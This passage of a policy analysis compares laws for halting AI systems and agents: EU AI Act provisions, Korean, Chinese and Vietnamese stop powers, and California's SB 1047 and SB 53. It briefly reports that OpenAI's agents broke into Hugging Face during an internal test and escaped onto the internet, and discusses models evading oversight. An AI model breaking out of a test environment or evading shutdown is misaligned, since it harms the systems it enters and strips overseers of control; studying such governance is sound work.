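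Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately take "the necessary corrective actions" (quoted from the copy of the law in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). These can mean fixing the system, withdrawing it, disabling it or recalling it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, defines withdrawal as preventing further supply. Customers who already have the system can therefore keep running it. Recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Only a recall or a direct order to disable the system would halt an agent that is already at work.

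The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out how national market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe toys and appliances, can order a halt to an AI system. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must first evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then normally have three months to object.

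Under Article 79, the authority can set a deadline much shorter than 15 working days, but only after completing its evaluation. This procedure is suited to removing a defective product from sale, and it would be useful against an agent that makes the same mistake for months. It will rarely help with an agent that causes damage within hours, as Knight Capital's trading program did when it lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

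A high-risk system can comply with every rule and still be dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, the national authority must require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

None of these powers lets a public authority press the Article 14 stop button itself. The button is part of the system that the provider supplies to the deployer, and the deployer chooses who may use it. The authority has powers over companies, among which Gardhouse and colleagues list unannounced inspections, entry to business premises, demands for documents and, under certain conditions, access to source code. An inspector could use these to find out exactly how the button works but would still have to order someone else to press it. The nearest thing to a direct halt is a request to an online service provider or another third party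 to restrict the interface through which customers' programs reach the system. That could cut an agent off from its model, but a company would still have to carry it out.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes enforcement of the Act as a hybrid. National authorities supervise AI systems, while the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", a group that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) equates with frontier models. A model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates it.

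Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request safety measures if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

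The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply with a request under Article 93 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 sets no deadline, and the Commission cannot use physical coercion without help from national authorities. The effect of a request would also depend on how the developer distributes the model. Withdrawing a model that runs only on the developer's servers would cut off every agent that relies on it, but any copies that people have downloaded would keep running. The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model would require.

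The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds detail on when a developer should act without a request. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign.

Under the Code, developers of systemic-risk models must always assess the risk of loss of control, meaning that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other three risks they must always assess are offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers must consider, among other things, whether a model can evade human oversight. They must also test it in ways that reveal what it can do with tools and supporting software, because a model that seems harmless in conversation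 may behave differently as an agent.

The withdrawal rule is in Measure 4.2. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a developer that finds a model's risk unacceptable must keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. The developer then adds safeguards and repeats the risk assessment. This comes close to a duty to stop a model, but the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.

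Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code does not discuss model-level oversight protocols or emergency stops. A developer could therefore have a thorough policy on when to withdraw a model but never have tested how quickly it can stop the agents running on that model.

The AI Office has to judge whether developers' assessments are sound, but it may have too few staff to do this well. It reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units whose work also includes promoting robotics. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for the office's senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

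### Two agents under the Act

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to fill 40 shop jobs. Over a weekend, the agent reads 900 applications, ranks them and emails rejections. A software company uses another agent to write changes to its online service and release them to customers without waiting for an engineer's approval.

The hiring agent is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Once the rules apply, its provider will have to design it so that people can oversee and interrupt it. The retailer will have to assign a competent overseer, tell applicants that it uses the system, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

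The agent could still work through the weekend, because no rule sets how often the overseer must check it. If a recruiter discovers on Monday that it has rejected everyone with a career break, the retailer will have to suspend it, since discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights. The stop button would protect applicants the agent hasn't yet assessed. Applicants already rejected would need the overseer to reverse the system's output, which helps only if the jobs are still open. Until the high-risk rules apply, applicants have to rely on older law, such as the EU data protection regulation's limits on fully automated decisions with significant effects.

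The coding agent is not normally high-risk, because writing and releasing software is not on the list. Its provider therefore doesn't have to give it a stop button under Article 14. The software company doesn't have to assign an overseer under Article 26, or suspend the agent if it starts deleting customers' records. Other laws, such as those on data protection or cybersecurity, may still apply to the damage.

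AAIF, an industry foundation, explains in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* that an agent's classification depends on what it does and where. The strength of the underlying model makes no difference, and the classification can change with the agent's job. If somebody connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, that is a new use and may be high-risk. A coding agent could also become high-risk if its provider intended it as a safety component of a power grid.

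Many agents are sold for almost any task, which makes them harder to classify. In draft guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues discuss, the Commission treats a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A careful provider of a coding agent will therefore exclude hiring, credit scoring and similar work in its instructions and contracts as well. In a study of 106 uses of AI, even experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

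The two agents may also have different supervisors. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, generally makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of a system when the same corporate group provides both the system and its general-purpose model. The AI Office therefore supervises the coding agent's provider if that company trained its own model, while a national authority supervises the hiring agent's provider if it is a software firm that pays for access to another company's model. National authorities supervise the retailer in both cases.

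A coding agent that causes harm without breaking any rule is difficult to stop under the Act. Article 79 covers all AI systems, but the authority must find that the system breaks a rule, and few rules apply to a coding agent. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous, but only if they are high-risk. The authority would have to show that the provider had misclassified the agent, use other product-safety powers, or leave the Commission to use its powers over the model.

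The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, their activity was much closer to the coding agent's work than to recruitment. It is debatable whether a laboratory test becomes a test in real-world conditions when the agents escape onto the internet.

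The Act classifies systems by the kind of decision they affect, not by how fast they act or how long they run unsupervised. That makes sense for a law meant to protect people who apply for jobs, loans or asylum. But it also means that the Act requires a stop button for the hiring agent, many of whose mistakes can wait a few days to be corrected, and not for the coding agent, which can damage a live service in minutes.

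### Does a stop button suit an agent?

The European Commission considers AI agents already covered by the AI Act. According to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, although agents are not a separate category. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also be grounds for designating it as a systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating their safety and security.

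The word "typically" has raised doubts about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported these doubts after Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, shared the Commission's first views following a question from the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky. An agent that did not qualify would be outside Articles 14 and 79, and only the rules for its model would apply. This will probably be rare, because the Act's definition of an AI system is broad and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents meet it.

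They themselves question Article 14, calling it naive to assume that a person can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They add that the company selling an agent must help overseers interpret its output and detect failures, but the model's developer does not have to disclose enough detail about the model for the company to do this. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe a "human oversight paradox", in which the law requires human control of systems whose purpose is to work without it.

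In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and the systems they use. This would help where each agent behaves acceptably by itself but their interaction causes harm. At the wholesaler, a control at that level could have stopped both the purchasing agent and its helper.

These objections are stronger against the stop button than against Article 14 as a whole. The article also allows measures that work before any harm occurs, such as holding each software release for approval or halting the agent after a set number of actions. A provider could meet much of the criticism by choosing such measures, but the article does not require an approval step or a limit on actions.

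### Standards, postponement and the powers already in force

Technical standards are meant to turn Article 14 into requirements that engineers can test. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards, including prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Most of the committee's members come from industry. In mid-2026, Gardhouse and colleagues wrote that the standards on high-risk systems were expected in the fourth quarter of the year. If the process fails, the Commission can issue its own binding specifications.

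Even a finished standard may leave many decisions to the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the standard on accuracy sets out metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. If the oversight standard takes the same approach, it could require a stop procedure without specifying how quickly it must work. Most providers assess their own compliance, and no regulator approves a system before it goes on sale. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has meanwhile issued its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

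The European Parliament and Council delayed the Act's high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, giving as reasons the late standards and delays in setting up national regulators and conformity checks. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. It also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support the learning of staff who work with AI, but they no longer have to ensure that those staff understand it sufficiently. Under a separate requirement, overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary training.

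According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 14, 20 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulators' powers are in Chapter IX, which kept its original date, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* as 2 August 2026.

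| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee and interrupt it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | Provider | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Must suspend use of a high-risk system that may present a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
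| 79 | National authority | Must order correction, withdrawal or recall of a risky system that breaks the rules | August 2026 |
| 82 | National authority | Must order measures against a high-risk system that complies but is still dangerous | August 2026 |
| 93 | Commission | May request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | August 2026 |

The authorities received their powers at least sixteen months before most of the duties they enforce take effect. For now, an authority can use Article 79 against a system that breaks a rule already in force, such as the ban on harmful manipulation or the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. It cannot use the article against a hiring agent just for lacking a stop button, because no provider has to supply one until December 2027. Article 82 has few uses until the high-risk categories take effect. Article 93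 does not depend on those categories, so the Commission can already ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model.

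## Stop powers in Korean, Chinese and Vietnamese law, 2020 to 2026

In an emergency, public authorities in South Korea and Vietnam can demand that a company halt a running AI system. They don't first have to complete the formal evaluation that the EU AI Act requires. Chinese regulators can also suspend AI services, but they use that power mainly to control what the services publish.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these powers. A hospital uses an agent to send medication orders to its wards overnight. At 2 a.m., the agent starts doubling doses, and a nurse notices.

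### South Korea's emergency shutdown

Korea's stop power dates from June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It is in Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a general law on digital technology whose 70 articles also cover data centres, internet addresses and the digital divide (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2020).

Perez reproduces the main parts of Article 60. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish minimum safety measures, including an emergency shutdown and the algorithm needed to carry it out, and may recommend that companies adopt them. Any central agency can request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The shutdown covers both operating the technology and providing it to outsiders, so it goes further than suspending a service while the system behind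 it keeps running.

A request to shut down is binding, but building a shutdown mechanism is only recommended. A company could therefore run an agent without one and, when the request arrives, argue that the lack of a mechanism is good cause for not complying. The paragraph does not define good cause. The hospital might also have a medical reason to refuse, since stopping the agent would delay correct orders for other patients.

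Perez's main objection is that the power is spread across the whole central government, with no institution dedicated to it. In the hospital's case, the health ministry, the science ministry or another agency could make the request. The request could go to the hospital, the company that sells the agent or the developer of the model. The article doesn't specify which agency should act or which company should carry out the shutdown, so Perez finds it hard to see how the power could work in an emergency.

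One advantage of this breadth is that the health ministry, which would probably hear about a dosing fault first, could act without having to persuade another ministry to do it. But its officials would need to know whom to call and what to ask for at any hour, and the article does not require them to prepare for that.

### The AI Framework Act and proposals on agents

South Korea's newer law, the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) calls it the world's first fully implemented AI law to apply across sectors. Operators must manage risks throughout a system's life and have arrangements to monitor and respond to safety accidents. Providers of high-impact AI must also assign people to manage and oversee it. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*,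 high-impact areas include student assessment and public institutions' decisions about who qualifies for a service. The government can add areas that significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The hospital's agent would probably count as high-impact.

Perez points out that overseeing a system and responding to accidents both depend on having a way to stop it, but the Act does not require one. The science minister can order an operator to cease or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. If the hospital's supplier had assigned nobody to oversee the agent, the minister could make the supplier stop providing it until somebody was in place. But if the agent doubled the doses even though the supplier had met all its duties, the minister would have no violation to act on.

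Such an order will usually come after harm has occurred. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage. It will also wait at least a year before it starts imposing fines.

Article 60 appears to remain available for faster action. The new Act governs AI matters unless another law has special provisions on them, as Digital Today also reports, and Article 60 looks like such a provision. The new Act also provides for funding research into how the emergency shutdown might work. That is sensible, but it suggests that the government did not yet know how to carry out a shutdown when it gained the power to request one.

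Military AI is largely outside the Framework Act. ZDNet Korea's *유용원·부승찬 의원 '국방인공지능법' 대표발의…미래 전장 핵심 'AI 기술 우위' 확보* (2026) describes a January bill to fill that gap. The bill would guarantee human intervention where an automated decision could seriously harm someone's life or body.

In June 2026 Korean lawmaker Kim Hyun and eleven colleagues introduced a bill that would make companies set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) also reports an August bill that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

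In *AI로 인류 멸종? 한국은 다른 것부터 고민해야 한다*, a September interview in OhmyNews, Kim said companies should solve the problem of uncontrollable AI, without the state taking the lead. Kim also said South Korea needed to build its own capabilities instead of joining a debate about slowing down.

A more detailed proposal followed on 30 November 2026, when Kwon Eun-jung, a law professor, presented an outline of a law to protect users of AI services. Kwon leads a research group that South Korea's media and communications regulator set up. 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장*, lists what the outline would require of companies that offer agents:

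- keeping the agent within the tasks the user has delegated
- asking the user to confirm important actions beforehand
- recording what the agent does on the user's behalf
- providing a function that stops the agent immediately

If an agent acted without the user's confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume that the company had been negligent. This presumption may do more good than the stop function, because it gives companies a financial reason to require the user's approval before an agent acts. The law would also apply to foreign companies and provide for representatives in South Korea, so officials would at least have someone to contact.

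Companies at the presentation worried about overlapping rules. Han Seung-hye, of an internet industry association, warned that service providers could end up responsible for technical elements they cannot change. A company that sells an agent but doesn't run the model has this problem. A prosecutor on the panel expected the ministries to spend years negotiating.

The proposal also conflicts with the government's preference for amending existing laws. By 19 October, members of the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills that mentioned AI. In early November the national AI committee decided that ministries should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. The committee allowed an immediate response where there is a confirmed danger to life, body or basic rights and a clear gap in the law.

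### China's service suspensions

China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, treat stopping mainly as a response to illegal content. A provider that discovers such content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Regulators can order a provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Perez describes suspension as the last step, after warnings and published criticism and then an order to correct the problem by a deadline.

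This procedure suits a chatbot that keeps producing forbidden text, but it would work poorly for the hospital's agent. A doubled dose is not illegal content, and a deadline for corrections would not protect the patients on the ward that night.

A 2024 technical document that officials use to assess these services requires each service to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Unlike the EU's cap on trading algorithms, this limit applies to the user's actions, and the system keeps running for everyone else.

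China's measures on human-like interactive AI, in force since 15 July 2026, come closer to a general stop duty. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and keep the relevant records. Regulators can suspend new registrations or related services, and order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections. App stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Providers must also set security requirements in advance for ending a service, and tell users before it ends.

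Perez sees the Chinese provisions as designed for information control. That description fits the 2023 measures better than the 2026 ones, under which a security threat is enough to require a stop. But both sets mostly stop a service from reaching its users, so work an agent had already passed to other systems could continue.

### Chinese rules for agents

Three Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator, issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists safety and controllability among the guidelines' principles. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, users must be able to see what an agent does and make the final decision. High-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing with the government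 and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The authorities also plan a national platform that gives agents digital identities, which could help officials identify who is responsible for an agent they need to stop.

The guidelines promote agents as well as restricting them. They identify 19 uses and aim for 70% adoption across major industries by 2027. The OhmyNews column *AI 에이전트가 치킨 주문하고 재테크까지* describes them as a licence that looks like regulation. A recall could eventually take a defective agent out of use at the hospital, but probably not quickly enough to prevent the next wrong dose.

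Chinese companies already use agents overnight. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026) describes a factory in Nanjing where an agent rearranges the warehouse at night to suit the next day's production orders. This has cut the monthly picking distance from more than 400 kilometres to 160. A right to the final decision has little practical effect there unless somebody approves the plan beforehand or is awake to interrupt it. The same report lists unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks holding back wider use.

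Also in May 2026, a Chinese standards committee published separate ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications. The guidelines call for people to maintain control and for service providers to set up emergency intervention mechanisms. They are not binding, so they do not legally require providers to be able to stop their systems.

In November, China's industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices sold with agents already installed. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) reports that the notice provides for risk assessment and tighter management of permissions and of how agents carry out tasks. It also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to use their apps. If device makers enforce those declarations, a bank could keep agents out of its app. That would limit in advance what an agent can do, but it would not stop an agent already working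 elsewhere.

Enforcement in 2026 seems to have focused more on who may offer an AI service and what it publishes than on stopping an agent that is causing damage. The OhmyNews column describes a four-month campaign against AI apps that began in late April. The campaign first targeted providers that had not registered their models, had weak safety review or failed to label AI-generated content, and then disinformation and low-quality material.

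### Vietnam's division of duties

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibility for stopping an AI system more completely than any other national law Perez surveyed. Under Article 12, if a system has a serious incident, its developer and provider must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall it, and notify the authorities. Organisations and individuals that use the system must record and report the incident and help resolve it. The competent state agency can also require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail first.

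If the hospital were in Hanoi and the doubled doses counted as a serious incident, its supplier would have to act without waiting for an official to contact it. The procedure would also clearly provide for the nurse's report. But the developer and the provider have the duty to apply technical measures, so the hospital could still depend on reaching someone at another company.

Article 35 temporarily allows the state to act without waiting for an incident. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the state authority in charge of AI can have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm.

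Oddly, the transitional rule in Article 35 is more precautionary than Article 12. Until it expires in September 2027, officials can use it to act on a risk from an older hospital agent before the agent has harmed anyone. If the hospital had bought the same agent in April 2026, Article 35 would not apply, and officials could act under Article 12 only after a serious incident.

### How the powers compare

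| Provision | Trigger | Who orders the halt | Who carries it out | What halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central agency | Developer, provider or user | The system and its service to outsiders |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | A violation, after an investigation | Science minister | Operator | The activity that breaks the Act |
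| China, 2023 measures | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Regulators | Provider | The service |
| China, 2026 measures | Major security threat | No order needed | Provider | Some functions or the whole service |
| China, 2026 measures | Refusal to correct | Regulators | Provider | The service |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Serious incident | State agency, though companies must also act unprompted | Developer and provider | The system |
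| Vietnam, Article 35 | Risk of serious harm from an older system | State AI authority | Not specified | The system |

South Korea's Article 60 has the best trigger for the hospital because it lets an agency act before a patient is injured. Vietnam's Article 12 divides the work better, since the companies know in advance that they must act. A law combining the two would still need a requirement to build and test the means of stopping a system, which neither country clearly imposes. The EU's "stop" button clause comes closer to such a requirement, but it covers only high-risk systems.

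In all three countries, officials depend on companies to stop an AI system. Some of those companies may be abroad, since most widely used agents rely on American models. A Korean or Vietnamese agency may therefore find it easier to reach a hospital that uses an agent than the firm that runs the model. The hospital can disconnect the agent from its wards, which is probably the most urgent step, but it cannot fix the model or protect other hospitals that use it.

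The laws provide the least guidance on restarting a system. Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence is required. Vietnam's agency can require a reassessment, but Article 12 sets no test for the system to pass. Under South Korea's Article 60, the hospital could have its agent switched off within minutes and then have no procedure for finding out when it may restart the agent.

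## California's shutdown bill of 2024 and the American rules that followed its veto

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047. Before training one of the largest AI models, a developer would have had to build a working means of shutting it down, which Korean and Vietnamese law do not require. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. California and New York have since passed laws that make developers report serious incidents, but neither law requires them to be able to shut down a model.

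### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. The operations threshold was ten times the one at which the EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk. According to a June 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), it was roughly ten times what any existing model had used. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operations threshold each year, while the $100 million would have changed only with inflation or a new law.

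Before training such a model, a developer had to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant halting the training, and also the model and all its derivatives if the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies trained a little further, and copies combined with other software.

An agent is a model combined with other software, so the last item could have extended the shutdown requirement to some agents. If the AI developer had sold the purchasing agent directly to the food wholesaler and run all of it, the developer would have needed a way to stop both the agent's program and the model. In the original example, a software company runs the program, so the developer would only have needed a way to stop the model.

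The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", a term it did not define, but it let each developer decide which conditions would require one. Developers would have had to describe those conditions in detail in a safety protocol and then follow it. A cautious company might have listed any unexplained attempt to evade monitoring, while a less cautious one might have listed only mass casualties. A developer without a working shutdown capability would have had some difficulty hiding it, because an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026 and the state's attorney general could have demanded the unredacted protocol.

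One clause required developers to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure, meaning assets and networks whose loss would seriously damage security, public health or safety in the state. AI developers would have found such disruption harder to plan for than a chemical plant's engineers do, because a hospital or water company may use a model through a software supplier that the developer knows only by an account number. The bill did not require developers to find out beforehand who depended on their models.

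SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have applied before training began, so it would have covered laboratory tests, which the EU AI Act mostly exempts. OpenAI would have needed a way to halt the model behind the Hugging Face break-in even if it had never released that model to anyone.

SB 1047 did not limit how long a model could run unsupervised. It mentioned lack of supervision only in its definition of "critical harm", the kind of disaster the bill aimed to prevent. One form of critical harm was mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

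### A second switch at the data centre

The bill also placed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters, many of which rent them to AI developers. A cluster counted if it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had sufficiently fast connections between its machines. Dividing the threshold for a covered model by that speed gives the shortest time such a cluster would need to train one:

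10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so the smallest clusters under the bill would have needed several weeks or more to train a covered model. When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

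This would have given a second company the means to stop a model when its developer could not or would not. Perez lists six sites where someone can halt an agent. The bill clearly covered two of them, the model's output and its servers, and sometimes a third, the program's server. But it did not specify when the cluster operator should use its switch. An operator that suspected a customer's model of misbehaving would have had to either cut off a very large client or do nothing, probably with little information about what the model was doing.

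The bill would have allowed much larger fines for developers than for cluster operators. A cluster operator without a shutdown capability faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation, and no more than $10 million in total for related violations. A developer faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train its model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that had just crossed the cost threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The developer fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer would not have owed them merely for lacking a shutdown capability.

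Only a court could have ordered a shutdown, and the attorney general would have had to ask for it. The June version of the bill expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model, in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final version referred more generally to injunctions and any other relief the court considered appropriate, which would probably have allowed the same orders. A judge can act quickly in an urgent case, but the attorney general would first have needed to learn of the problem, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

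### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release their models openly, so anyone can download, change and run a copy on their own machines, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. An early draft of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown so awkwardly that developers of open models feared they would have to build in a way to do it anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the requirement would impede open releases, and that liability should fall on the user who intends harm, not on a developer who cannot foresee every use.

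Legislators changed the definition in response. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in June that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than the model itself, and that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The June definition still listed "a covered model" without limiting it to models the developer controlled. The final text added that limit.

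The change resolved the objection to the shutdown rule, but the bill would no longer have required anyone to be able to stop a downloaded copy on a private server. The rule for clusters would have closed part of this gap, since it covered any model run by a sufficiently large customer, but it would not have covered a small company running one copy on a few rented machines. That is a serious limitation for agents, which can do considerable damage on modest hardware.

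Developers of open models had a better argument against another part of the bill, which barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm. This rule covered derivatives even when someone else controlled them. The developer remained responsible for a copy that another person had trained further, unless that person used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computing power needed to make a covered model.

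The committee, which supported the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model under so much additional training. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000 further tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour, or one token for every 65 million in the original training. The leaked figures may be wrong, but even with a large error, altering a model would take far less training than the amount that would have shifted responsibility for it. The final bill eased the problem by requiring "reasonable care" instead of a guarantee, but a developer planning an open release would still have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

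### The arguments and the veto

The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, two groups that campaign on the risks of AI. Supporters argued that the state should set rules before a disaster, and that the bill's rules applied only to companies able to spend $100 million on computing. The committee said the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to be doing. It also quoted a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that corporate governance alone would not change this.

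Trade associations replied that the bill regulated the technology instead of its dangerous uses, and that some of its requirements were vague or technically infeasible. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, predicted that it would entrench the largest developers. Not all AI companies agreed with the associations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" in a letter to Newsom quoted in TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

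The governor objected mainly to using a model's size as the test. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law limited to the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". Newsom also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system was working in a high-risk environment, making critical decisions or using sensitive data. The governor accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

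Newsom did not discuss the shutdown requirement in his veto message, although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) listed it among the bill's main provisions. The objection to strict standards for basic functions is weaker against this requirement than against the others. A developer needs only one means of shutting down a model, however customers use it, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can presumably build one for much less than the $100 million it spent on training.

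The point about smaller models is stronger, because an agent built on a cheap model can delete a company's records as thoroughly as one built on an expensive one. But the EU sorts systems by use, as Newsom seemed to prefer, and as a result doesn't require a stop button for most coding agents. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut down the model behind a coding agent if the model was large enough.

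In September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea and told a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, as The Indian Express (2026) reported.

### Reports instead of shutdowns

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The new law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Newsom had objected to regulating by size. It drops the shutdown requirement for both developers and cluster operators.

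The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight. A company could meet these requirements with a detailed shutdown procedure, or with a plan to investigate and inform its board.

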